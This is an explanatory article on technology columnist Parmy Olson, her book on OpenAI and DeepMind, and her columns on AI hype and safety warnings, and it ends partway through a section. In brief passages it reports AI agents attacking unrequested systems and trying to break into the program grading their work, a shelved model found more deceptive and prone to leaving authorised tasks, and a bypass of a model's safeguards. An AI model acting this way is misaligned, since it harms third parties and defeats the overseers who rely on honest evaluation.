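# Parmy Olson's Bloomberg Opinion column on AI companies

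## Olson's column and her book on OpenAI and DeepMind

Parmy Olson is a London-based technology columnist for Bloomberg Opinion, the financial news company's commentary arm. She writes about artificial intelligence, social media and technology regulation, and much of her work is about the few companies that build the most capable AI systems. Her book *Supremacy: AI, ChatGPT, and the Race That Will Change the World* (2024) is a history of two of them, OpenAI and DeepMind, and of how each came to depend on a much larger company. It won the 2024 Financial Times and Schroders Business Book of the Year award.

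Olson was a reporter for about sixteen years before she became a columnist. She joined Forbes in October 2005 to cover markets, later ran its London bureau and then moved to technology, according to Roush's *WSJ hires Forbes reporter Olson in London* (2019). The Wall Street Journal hired her in April 2019. There she covered subjects including AI and surveillance, and investigated companies that exaggerated what their AI could do. Bloomberg Opinion announced her appointment in late July 2021 in a staff memo, which Roush reprinted in *Bloomberg Opinion adds three new staffers* (2021).

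Bloomberg expects its news reporters to keep their own views out of their copy, but Olson's opinion columns argue for hers. She interviews people and looks up figures as a reporter would, but she picks the subject, draws the conclusion and speaks for herself, not for the company. Bloomberg also syndicates its columns, selling them to other outlets that reprint them, often under a different headline, so her work reaches readers beyond Bloomberg's paywall. The Indian broadcaster NDTV is a regular customer. Its index of her pieces, NDTV's *Parmy Olson*, goes back to October 2022 and includes an excerpt from *Supremacy* that ran in September 2024.

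Some terms recur in her writing. An AI lab is a company or division that builds the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most mental tasks, and there is no agreed test for it. Existential risk is the possibility that AI ends human civilisation or permanently ruins its prospects. AI safety is research on making AI systems do what people intend and on preventing severe harm from them. AI ethics is research on harms AI already does, such as bias, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. Olson mostly sympathises with the ethicists. In her review, netwars' *Supremacy* (2024), the technology writer Wendy Grossman took from the book that ethicists get 1% or less of the funding that goes to people working on the safety of superintelligent machines.

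### The argument of *Supremacy*

Olson told Hendrix (2024), in *The Race for AI Supremacy*, an interview for the website Tech Policy Press, that her book *Supremacy* is "really a story about control". She would have called it *Governance* if she had thought a book with that title would sell. A company's governance structure is the legal form, board and ownership rules that decide who controls it, and most of the events in the book affect these structures.

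Olson's account starts with what the two founders wanted. Demis Hassabis, a London chess prodigy, decided during a tournament in his teens that all the brainpower in the room would be better used to cure disease or solve some other large problem, and he later came to see building AGI as his way of doing that. Sam Altman, who grew up in St. Louis and rose through the Silicon Valley startup accelerator Y Combinator, expected AGI to make everyone on earth richer. Olson was struck that both men worried less about killer robots than about a single corporation owning AGI, and each designed an unusual governance structure to prevent that.

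Building powerful AI takes data, computing power and very expensive researchers. Neither ordinary venture capital nor a university could pay for all that, as Grossman notes in her review, but the largest technology companies could. Hassabis took money from Google and Altman from Microsoft, and their humanitarian goals faded because the companies paying for the work were, in Olson's words to Hendrix, "optimizing for profit and growth". She compares the pull of these companies to gravity.

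Olson's argument extends beyond the two disappointed founders to the public. In *AI's Journey from Good Intentions to Supremacy and Exploitation*, her summary of the book, she lists what she thinks the public lost. The six biggest technology companies reached a combined market value of nearly $16 trillion. The share of academic papers with ties to companies like Google and Microsoft more than tripled in a decade, reaching 66 percent in 2022. OpenAI and DeepMind stopped sharing details of their training data and methods, so independent researchers could hardly check the systems for harm. When researchers at Google and the University of Washington published a paper in 2021 on bias in language models, Google fired two of them.

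That is a lot to conclude from the history of two labs, and the evidence about them is uneven. Other journalists had already covered OpenAI closely, while the DeepMind material came largely from Olson's own reporting.

### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google

Hassabis started DeepMind in 2010 with the researcher Shane Legg and a childhood friend, Mustafa Suleyman. Olson said on the podcast Keen On America that they planned it over lunches at an Italian chain restaurant near University College London because a scientist who talked about AGI on campus then risked ridicule. Investors in Britain were wary too. Within a few years Facebook, Google and Microsoft were offering DeepMind's engineers two or three times their salaries, and Hassabis concluded that he would have to take a large company's money or sell.

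Facebook offered $800 million for DeepMind. The founders wanted an ethics board with some independent members and legal control of AGI if the lab ever built it, but Mark Zuckerberg refused. Google offered $650 million, agreed to the board, and bought the lab in 2014. On these figures, the founders gave up $150 million for a promise about governance. Olson told her host, Andrew Keen, that the promised board "never actually happened".

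A better chance seemed to come in 2015, when Google reorganised itself as a conglomerate, Alphabet, and let units such as the self-driving car business Waymo become separate companies. Google told DeepMind's founders that they could do the same. The founders spent years working with lawyers to design a new kind of company. Olson likened it to a non-governmental organisation or a UN body, and called it a "global interest corporation" when she spoke to Hendrix. (The Keen transcript has "general interest corporation".) Its board was to consist of eminent outsiders. DeepMind approached Barack Obama, Al Gore, and people connected to the UN and to universities, and some of them agreed to serve.

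Hassabis and his colleagues were confident enough to fly the whole staff to Scotland and announce the plan at a retreat. They had some reason for confidence. Olson found in her reporting for the book that Google had signed a term sheet agreeing to fund the new organisation with $15 billion over ten years. A term sheet sets out the main terms of a deal before the binding contracts.

Google then changed its mind. Olson partly attributes this to the departure of Larry Page, the Google co-founder who had courted Hassabis, shared his belief in AGI and left DeepMind largely alone. Without Page, Hassabis had no friend in the top leadership. During the pandemic, Google executives told him that they would not let the lab leave and would integrate it more closely. Olson did not know which executive told him, though she assumed it was Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. Speaking in 2024, she was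 also unsure whether Hassabis told his staff in April 2020 or April 2021. The later date fits the reporting at the time.

Olson was the first to reveal DeepMind's attempt to break away, in the Wall Street Journal in May 2021, according to Porchlight Books' author biography, *Parmy Olson*. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) summarized the Journal's story. Alphabet had called off the talks in late April. DeepMind's leaders had proposed several arrangements, including a partial spin-out and a legal structure of the kind nonprofits use. Instead, DeepMind would answer to an ethics board made up mostly of Google executives, nearly the opposite of what the founders had asked for in 2014. Olson's book added the names of the people approached, the Scottish retreat and the $15 billion.

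Google has since integrated DeepMind more closely into the company. In April 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to catch up with rivals, as Alba and Love reported in *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (2023). In August 2026 Hassabis moved from chief executive to chairman, and Google did not name a new chief executive. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over daily operations as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. Nolan reported in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026) that DeepMind engineers said the lab was losing some of its independence. One called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". Google disputed this and said that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and its autonomy in research.

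Olson had not predicted this. In 2024 she told Keen there was "every possibility" that Hassabis would become the next head of Google, which she had heard from former executives of both companies. The reorganisation fits her book's thesis much better than it fits that forecast, but it is not a clear example of a parent company seizing AGI from idealists. Nolan describes a lab that had missed three release dates for its Gemini 3.5 Pro model and fallen behind on coding tools, and a parent company that may simply have lost patience.

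Nolan's article also contains a better example of what the failed plan might have changed. In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed an open letter asking Pichai to reconsider, but they had little other recourse. The board Hassabis wanted might have had a vote, although in Olson's account the founders had AGI in mind, not contracts for existing models.

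### OpenAI's change of legal form

OpenAI began in 2015, partly as an answer to Google's purchase of DeepMind. Elon Musk had invested in DeepMind and seen some of its research, and he did not want Google to be the only company with AGI. He, Altman and several others set OpenAI up as a nonprofit that would be open about its work and owe nothing to any investor. Altman's lab thus started with the independence from a corporate owner that Hassabis was trying to get for DeepMind.

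In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary, controlled by the nonprofit, to raise the large sums it needed. Microsoft has since invested more than $13 billion and reportedly had a claim on roughly 49 percent of the profits, according to The Decoder. The nonprofit's board made serious use of its power once, when it dismissed Altman in November 2023. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman returned within five days.

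*Supremacy* came out before OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. OpenAI at first planned to split the business from the nonprofit completely, but it dropped that plan in May 2025 and completed a compromise on 28 October. The nonprofit is now the OpenAI Foundation, and the business is a public benefit corporation, which must legally weigh a stated mission alongside shareholders' returns. OpenAI's *Our structure* puts the Foundation's stake at 26 percent (worth about $130 billion at the time), Microsoft's at roughly 27 percent, and that of employees and other investors at 47 percent. The Foundation will receive more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over fifteen years.

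On paper, the Foundation has more power than its 26 percent stake suggests, because it alone appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025) that the nonprofit "remains in control". But the Foundation and the company have nearly the same directors, so the board is mostly overseeing itself, which is a weak check. When the deal closed, Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety and security committee, was the only Foundation director without a vote on the company's board. OpenAI promised that a second director would join him within a year. The University of Western Australia's commentary *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* describes the result as "a profit-seeking enterprise with a charitable shareholder".

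Microsoft's influence over OpenAI now comes mainly from contracts. Under the terms OpenAI (2025) published with the restructuring, Microsoft keeps rights to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, including any post-AGI models. If OpenAI declares it has built AGI, a panel of independent experts must verify the claim. OpenAI committed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing power.

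Musk, who had long since fallen out with Altman, tried to have a court undo the change. According to Fortune (2026), the jury had to consider whether Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had created a charitable trust in their early dealings with Musk and later violated it. The jurors did not decide either question. In May 2026, after two hours of deliberation, they found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted their finding and dismissed the claims, as OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) recounts. Altman and OpenAI had denied promising to remain a nonprofit, and no court has ruled on whether they made that promise.

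Three weeks later OpenAI announced that it had filed confidentially for a stock market listing, though Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*, noted that it had not settled on a date. In a long post published alongside the announcement, Altman argued against leaving AI under the control of a handful of companies or governments, according to Business Today's *OpenAI files for IPO, says AI should not concentrate power* (2026). Olson says that Altman, who now runs one of those companies, started with much the same fear in 2015.

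Olson told Keen that both labs in *Supremacy* had become "de facto product arms" of the big technology companies. That description still fits DeepMind well, but it fits OpenAI poorly. OPB put OpenAI's value at $852 billion at the time of the verdict, and Nolan reports that Google has lost ground to OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which belongs to a larger company. Olson's claim still holds for OpenAI's purpose, because a charity that meant to owe nothing to investors now has to satisfy many of them.

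### Could it have gone differently?

Olson made two concessions to Hendrix that bear on how to read the book. One was about motive. "I don't see any real Machiavellian intent for either of these figures," she said of Altman and Hassabis. In her view, they gave ground because they wanted to reach AGI and could not pay for it otherwise, though some people might call that selling out and others compromise. This concession does little to weaken her account of the pull of money, which does not depend on either man having bad intentions.

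Olson's other concession is harder to reconcile with her book. Hendrix asked whether the labs could ever have kept to their ethical vision, or whether the need for capital was always going to defeat it. Olson replied that, in the world as it is, "maybe that would've always been the inevitable outcome". If so, *Supremacy* explains less than it seems to, because it spends much of its length on the schooldays, temperaments and rivalry of two men, which matter little if the price of computing had already settled the result. The years DeepMind spent with its lawyers would have been wasted from the start, and it would be odd to reproach anyone for compromising. But inevitability would strengthen the book's practical lesson. If even sincere founders with clever charters cannot keep to their ethical vision, the restraint has to come from outside the company, as Olson concludes.

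Olson's own reporting, though, makes the outcome look less inevitable than she allowed. Google signed a term sheet for $15 billion but backed out after DeepMind's protector had gone, and DeepMind had nothing strong enough to force it to complete the deal. OpenAI gave up its plan for a complete split during nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who have legal authority over charities and, unlike Hassabis's would-be board members, could have gone to court. Both episodes suggest that the outcome depended on whether anyone outside the company had enforceable rights. The financial pressure was in the same direction both times. In any case, two companies are too few to show that an outcome was inevitable.

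### Reception and later accounts

Olson's book won the £30,000 Financial Times and Schroders award in December 2024. The judges look for the "most compelling and enjoyable insight into modern business issues". Roula Khalaf, the newspaper's editor and chair of the panel, praised a "deeply reported account" that framed the development of AI as a thrilling race. Peter Harrison, the chief executive of Schroders, called the book timely and said its insights were impossible to find elsewhere, The Bookseller reported. These are reasons to admire the reporting and storytelling, but they don't show whether Olson is right about corporate control.

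The Publishers Weekly reviewer of *Supremacy* (2024) mildly complained that the race between Altman and Hassabis involved surprisingly little direct conflict, apart from a tense dinner in 2020 at which Hassabis accused Altman of helping bad actors by releasing GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Grossman did not object to the parallel stories, because she thought that in both cases "they fought the money, and the money won."

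Michael Hiltzik, business columnist of the Los Angeles Times, made a more basic objection in *A new book chronicles the battle over AI*, writing that the book never properly asks whether AI is worth a battle. He thought Olson was "overly captivated" by the technology's potential and too quick to pass over seventy years of inflated predictions about it. He complained that she doesn't seriously consider whether AI may be less impressive than it seems until about halfway through the book. He thought the current systems could produce only generic prose, like that in press releases and student essays, and might fade as other fashions in technology had.

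When Keen raised the Los Angeles Times review, he presented it as a complaint that Olson had neglected ethics. She replied that a whole section in the middle of the book deals with the ethics of AI and that the last quarter is "almost like a polemic". That is a fair reply, but Hiltzik had not quite made that complaint. He was right that Olson took the importance of the technology more or less for granted, though later developments have supported her assumption. By 2026 AI companies were selling tools that write software and take on multistep office work, and Google, as Nolan reports, was trying to catch up with rivals whose coding tools were well ahead of its own.

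Karen Hao's later book *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI, describes the same shift from nonprofit to commercial company, and so supports Olson's account of what happened. Hao is more critical of OpenAI's motives. Where Olson describes ideals giving way to money, Hao thinks the grand mission was useful to OpenAI all along, because it attracted talent and money and was vague enough to justify each change of course. If Hao is right, "no Machiavellian intent" is too generous to Altman.

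Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), a portrait of Hassabis, draws on more than thirty hours of conversation with him, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Sebastian Mallaby’s New CFR Book Details the Rise of DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis*. Olson relied a good deal on people who had worked at the two labs. Mallaby's access makes his book the better source on what Hassabis believed he was doing. It is less useful for explaining why Google abandoned a deal it had signed, since Hassabis was affected by that decision but didn't make it.

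## Her view that warnings of catastrophe help AI companies sell

Capital Brief's *AI leaders can’t sell doom and expect applause* recounts how the heads of the leading AI labs, including Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, signed a one-sentence public statement in May 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and other executives also signed it. Olson responded the following month in *We should worry more about AI’s creators than AI itself*, calling the alarm "great news for leading AI companies".

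### The argument of June 2023

Her first reason was that talk of extinction makes a product look powerful. A business buyer who hears that a technology might one day wipe out humanity may conclude that it could do a lot for the business today. Vague warnings help because listeners can imagine the technology's abilities for themselves. Olson's example was DeepMind. Hassabis and Shane Legg talked openly about the dangers of AGI when they first approached investors such as the venture capitalist Peter Thiel, and they received funding.

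The example shows that the danger didn't put investors off, but it doesn't show that the danger attracted them. DeepMind also had no product to sell at the time. And in Olson's own account of the later sale to Google, the founders took a lower offer in return for a promised ethics board, which would be odd if they had talked about danger only to raise money.

Olson's second reason was that fear of a distant disaster draws attention away from rules and research that could hurt the companies now. The European Union was about to vote on its AI Act, which would require OpenAI to disclose the copyrighted material it used to develop ChatGPT. An advocacy group wanted the US Federal Trade Commission to investigate OpenAI. The field of AI ethics was short of money and attention after several technology companies dismissed researchers or closed whole teams.

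Others have since put this more strongly. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compared the labs with the cigarette makers whose executives met at New York's Plaza Hotel in December 1953 and decided to call for more research. Kayser-Bril argues that AI companies flood the debate with harms that haven't happened yet, whereas tobacco companies sowed doubt about a harm that scientists had already found. The linguist Emily Bender similarly told the BBC that the companies direct attention to a threat to humanity and away from environmental damage and exploited labour (quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026).

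This could happen without a conspiracy, since it requires only that public attention is scarce and that companies are happy to see it go elsewhere. But Olson shows in her column that the two things happened at the same time, without showing that one caused the other.

She also asked why, if the labs believed there was even a tiny chance that their technology could end civilisation, they would "build it in the first place". She thought the question was especially awkward for AI builders with longtermist views. Longtermists hold that the far future matters so much that even a very small risk of extinction should outweigh almost everything else.

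Olson made an exception for computer scientists who had argued for years that AI systems need careful alignment with human values, writing that she had "no issue with these scientists." Her own proposal was partly meant for people like them. If outsiders start examining AI systems now and learn to do it well, they will be better able to prevent a catastrophe later. This argument for outside scrutiny holds even if every warning about extinction is correct.

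### People who warn without selling

A sales motive can't explain why Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the 2023 statement, because neither was selling a chatbot. Hinton had left Google that same month so that he could speak freely about AI's risks, and Bengio was a professor in Montreal. A sales motive may explain why executives repeated the warning so readily and why it got so much attention. Olson thought it ludicrous that extinction had become an acceptable subject for dinner with the in-laws, but she gave no argument in the column that Hinton and Bengio were wrong.

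Lab employees are a less clear case. In July 2026, 1,386 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They aren't disinterested, since they work for the companies, but it's hard to see how the request would help the companies sell anything. That autumn, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI went further, writing that no lab had solved alignment well enough to go on "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in Sloan, *Pacing consensus*, 2026).

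Amodei has answered Olson's question about why anyone would build the technology, although he wasn't addressing her. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) starts from the premise that many others can and will build powerful AI. He argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully developers train and test their models and whether they hold a model back when something looks wrong, so a careful company at the front can improve the whole industry. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies then nearly always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top".

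This answer makes building the technology consistent with fearing it, but any lab can use it. OpenAI's founders didn't want Google to be the only company with AGI, and Anthropic's founders thought OpenAI was too careless, so the same reasoning has twice led people to start another competitor in the race they wanted to make safer. Amodei concedes part of this when he writes that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

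A more general reply to Olson is that a motive to exaggerate doesn't make a claim false. Drug companies have a strong motive to say that their drugs work, and some of the drugs do work. But the motive does make the company's word weaker evidence. If a lab would issue the same warning whether or not the danger were real, the warning is almost no evidence either way, and we have to look at outside evidence or at things the lab does that would make no sense if the warning were only advertising.

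The warnings have become more specific since 2023, when Olson complained that they were vague. She was largely right at the time. But by September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had described an incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the program grading their work. Amodei also wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time couldn't do such things.

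Amodei now also wants legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators working inside the labs, and would limit how fast AI can improve itself. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that labs talk about catastrophe to avoid scrutiny. *AI's big beasts aren't really scared of their products* (Doctorow, 2026) suggests a different motive, that the American giants would love to stop fighting each other and to have protection from China. That may be true, but if resisting regulation and asking for it both count as self-interest, a lab's actions can't be used to test the theory. Olson's narrower complaint still holds, since none of Amodei's proposals is about copyright, bias or privacy.

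### New fears in April 2026

Olson returned to the subject three years later, in a column that Bloomberg ran as *AI's White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype* (2026) and Singapore's Straits Times as *AI's doomsday hype highlights the dark art of marketing* (2026). "Fear, it turns out, is the ultimate sales pitch," she wrote. Executives now talked less about extinction and more about AI destroying jobs and threatening cybersecurity. She cited Amodei's forecast that half of entry-level office jobs could disappear within five years, and Anthropic's announcement that its new model, Mythos, was too dangerous for general release.

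The newer fears, about jobs and hacking, fit her theory better than extinction did. No company would profit from human extinction, but an employer who hears that software could do half of the junior office work also learns how much it might save on payroll. A bank that fears AI-assisted hackers has a reason to want the best AI for its own defense.

The economics writer Noah Smith had argued the opposite two weeks earlier in *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen* (Smith, 2026). He imagined a microwave salesman who explains that the oven will also paralyse the family and may well kill everyone. Smith and Olson are partly talking about different audiences. Smith's example concerns households, for whom the pitch is terrible, while Olson's evidence concerns investors and businesses.

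AI companies have found that frightening the public can hurt them. In April 2026, after attacks on industry leaders, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, asked the industry to tone down its rhetoric (Angelo, 2026, *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’*). By late May, Altman thought a jobs apocalypse unlikely, while the Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah told a Vatican conference that AI might displace human labour "at very large scale", according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026). Altman would have been foolish to drop fear if it were really the ultimate sales pitch. In *The AI jobs crisis no one is talking about*, Olson later accused the lab leaders of "giving us whiplash" with their changing stories on employment. Her criticism is fair, but it supports the claim that executives tell whatever story suits them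 at the time, frightening or not, which is looser than the claim she made in April.

### Anthropic's safety mission as a commercial advantage

Anthropic is the best test of Olson's view because no other large lab has talked about danger so persistently or tied its identity so closely to safety. Her February 2026 column on the company, *Anthropic's secret weapon is its cult of safety*, mostly described sincere belief.

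The column came out in a week when software and financial stocks lost $300 billion, apparently because of a new legal product from Anthropic. The company had about 2,000 employees, roughly half as many as OpenAI, and said it had launched more than 30 products and features in January alone. Olson attributed part of this speed to the safety mission, because people who agree about why they're there waste less time on the internal friction that slows down Google and Microsoft. Twice a month Amodei gathers the staff for a "Dario Vision Quest", a long talk about trustworthy AI, geopolitics and jobs. Boris Cherny, one of the lead engineers, told her, "We exist to make AI safe."

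She thought the mission also improved the product. Researchers at Scale, a company that Meta backs, ranked Anthropic's models among the most honest on the market. They made things up less often and more readily admitted to not knowing. Business customers like that, and Anthropic was winning more of them.

It is hard to tell how much of Anthropic's success comes from its mission. Olson relied on interviews with insiders and on a remark by Sebastian Mallaby, Hassabis's biographer, that armies fight better for a noble cause. Mallaby also told her that Anthropic concentrated on one very good coding tool while OpenAI chased several things at once, and her column doesn't separate this more mundane explanation from the effect of the mission.

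In 2023 Olson asked whether the people who warn of catastrophe believe what they say, and she suspected that many didn't. At Anthropic they evidently do, and the belief makes money anyway. This doesn't refute her claim that warnings help companies sell, but it removes the suggestion that the warnings must be insincere. She ended a later column by asking whether Anthropic's culture would hold as the stakes rose. The company was then raising $10 billion at a valuation of $350 billion, and she had seen Google and OpenAI drift from their founding ideals once they had investors to satisfy.

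Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, an essay from June 2026, reaches a similar view of the company but finds it more worrying. Its writer has some sympathy with people who call the warnings marketing, but concludes that Anthropic believes them. That belief, the essay argues, is why so many self-serving decisions feel principled from the inside, whereas an insincere company might at least know when it was making excuses. For example, when Anthropic released a new model that summer, it began keeping all customers' data for 30 days, including data from businesses to which it had promised no retention. It gave safety as the reason. Usage data is also extremely valuable for training better models, although Anthropic said it wouldn't train on this data.

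### Was Mythos hyped?

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and gave access only to a small group of vetted companies, including Apple and Amazon. RTÉ's *Fail Safe* reported that within weeks the model had found thousands of vulnerabilities, some in major operating systems. Anthropic said it restricted access to give defenders more time to harden their systems, according to Goldman (2026) in Fortune. Olson called the evidence "unsettling" in the same April column in which she treats fear as a sales technique. She evidently thought a warning could be both well founded and good marketing.

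Olson's late May column, *Anthropic's Latest AIs Are Making Customers Uneasy* (2026), opens with Amodei cutting short a European trip because Mythos was taking up so much of his time. The trip was to include a gathering of 50 chief executives at an Oxfordshire mansion. Uneasy customers complicate the view that fear sells, though the guest list suggests that customers can be both uneasy and interested.

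In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards, to the public. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus saw the release as confirming a pattern he summed up as "Scare, hype, release." In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he pointed out that the world hadn't ended, that Anthropic's valuation had leapt after the April announcement, and that the supposedly dangerous model was now on sale to anyone who could pay. He saw the same pattern in 2019, when OpenAI held back a language model called GPT-2 as too dangerous and released it later. Amodei co-wrote that announcement.

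Marcus is right about the pattern, but the same pattern would appear if Anthropic had been telling the truth. A company that wanted to give defenders a head start would also withhold the model, wait a couple of months and then sell a version with safeguards, and if the plan worked, nothing terrible would happen. Gizmodo offered a third explanation, that Anthropic probably lacked the computing power to serve everyone at once. Altman also accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing, according to Neowin's *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*, but he runs its main competitor, so his word deserves as much skepticism as Amodei's.

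After the release, someone found a way around Fable's safeguards, and the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals. In practice, this meant switching off both Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer. Stratechery quotes Anthropic as replying that the demonstration had turned up only a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them without any trick. The government had taken the danger seriously enough to shut down a product, while Anthropic, which had raised the alarm in April, argued that this particular case wasn't alarming. Anthropic may well have been right about the specific flaws, but it played down the danger when it began losing customers because of it.

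Whether Mythos was as capable as Anthropic claimed is a separate question, and some of the evidence doesn't depend on trusting the company. In July, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK, a digital signature method that was a candidate to become a US standard. The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Experts had reviewed the scheme for two years without finding it, and the model needed 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing. Other cryptographers can check such an attack themselves, and HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Nobody had deployed HAWK, so the finding put no one in danger. It makes "hype" a poor description of what the model could do,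 but it doesn't prove that withholding Mythos was necessary.

### Shelved models and slower training

A lab whose warnings were only advertising would have no reason to give up anything valuable because of them. Two decisions in the autumn of 2026 come close to such a sacrifice.

OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) cites the Wall Street Journal's report that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorised tasks. This fits poorly with the marketing theory, because admitting that its model failed does little for a company's image. But a model that deceives its users is also a bad product, so ordinary quality control might have led to the same decision. OpenAI had a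 successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on the market in November.

Anthropic's decision looks more expensive. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on 30 November Amodei disclosed a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in training the company's next model. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving future ones, and Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the news. One morning's trading proves little, but investors clearly didn't treat the delay as a serious loss, so it is weak evidence of Anthropic's sincerity.

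Forecasters doubt that the measures will achieve much. The AI Futures Project, a group that models how fast AI may advance, estimated in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) that the training delay would set back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates, using the same group's model, that the 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 37 days. The effect is small because research continues during the wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

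These estimates are about how much the delays help the world, which is different from how much Anthropic loses from them. A company could give up a good deal of its lead and still gain the world only three days. Amodei writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue and parts of its commercial lead for its mission, but he is describing his own company.

The harshest critics of the delay don't think Anthropic exaggerates the danger. Lifland wants the labs to pause AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's first essay on pacing to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14 days, he decided that he should have said 85 instead of 50 (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström,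 2026).

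## Her checks on claims about AI's abilities and its effect on jobs

In August 2019, when she was a reporter at the Wall Street Journal, Olson and a colleague published *AI Startup Boom Raises Questions of Exaggerated Tech Savvy*, a report on start-ups that used the AI label to attract customers and investors. Its main example was Engineer.ai, which said its AI largely automated the making of mobile apps. According to the extract on Slashdot (2019), the reporters read company documents and spoke to current and former staff, who indicated that human engineers in India and elsewhere did most of the work. The company replied that it had only ever claimed to automate the repetitive parts, as Analytics India Magazine's *Should Engineer.Ai Be Blamed For Exaggerated Claims?* recounts.

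Engineer.ai later renamed itself Builder.ai and won backing from Microsoft and Qatar's sovereign wealth fund. Bloomberg's *Microsoft-Backed Builder.ai Set for Bankruptcy After Cash Seized* (2025) reported that a lender seized $37 million from the company's accounts in May 2025, leaving it with $5 million and headed for bankruptcy. The company had told creditors to expect $220 million in sales for 2024. The actual figure was about $50 million, according to Bloomberg's *Startup Builder.ai Overestimated Sales by 300% to Creditors* (2025).

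Olson's 2019 report was about Builder.ai's product at the time, and anyone who repeated it in 2025 was wrong about the technology. Many people nevertheless took the company's collapse as proof that the report was right, and eWeek was one of several outlets to report that 700 engineers had been posing as AI. *Builder.ai did not “fake AI with 700 engineers”*, a correction by the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, which had repeated the story itself, found from talking to former staff that this was untrue. By 2024 Builder.ai had a working code generator, which about 15 engineers had built on top of GPT and Claude models. The hundreds of outsourced programmers were making apps for clients, a service the company also sold. Builder.ai failed because it had apparently misled its lenders about revenue.

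Her other well-known check was a single question to Google's press office. In December 2023 Google published a video in which its new model, Gemini, seemed to watch a person's hands and drawings and chat about them aloud. A spokesperson told Bloomberg Opinion that Google had made it by "using still image frames from the footage, and prompting via text". The voice in the video was reading out typed prompts. The blog post *Google’s Tricky Gemini Demo* reproduces the passage of Olson's column that quotes the spokesperson.

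Google had disclosed part of this. It acknowledged in the video's description that it had shortened delays and trimmed answers, and Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's leaders, pointed to a company blog post that explained the method, as Android Authority reported. Sissie Hsiao, a Google vice president, insisted that the video was "completely real" (Robison (2023), *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*). Her claim is defensible if she meant that Gemini produced the answers. But the video would have led viewers to believe that they could hold a live conversation with the model, and Olson was right that this was false.

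### The reply to Matt Shumer

In February 2026 Olson replied to "Something Big Is Happening", a post by the entrepreneur and investor Matt Shumer that drew more than 80 million views on X. Shumer predicted that AI tools would soon displace lawyers, wealth managers and other professionals. In *The AI panic ignores something important — the evidence* (Olson, 2026), she observed that the 4,783-word post cited no data showing that millions of office workers would lose their jobs any time soon. Shumer offered anecdotes, such as leaving his laptop and coming back to finished code.

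Olson thought investors were making the same mistake. In late 2025 they had sold shares because AI might be a bubble, and a few weeks later they sold other shares because AI might destroy software and finance companies. The figures had hardly changed in between. National productivity was up slightly but within its historic range. She then cited four pieces of evidence against the post.

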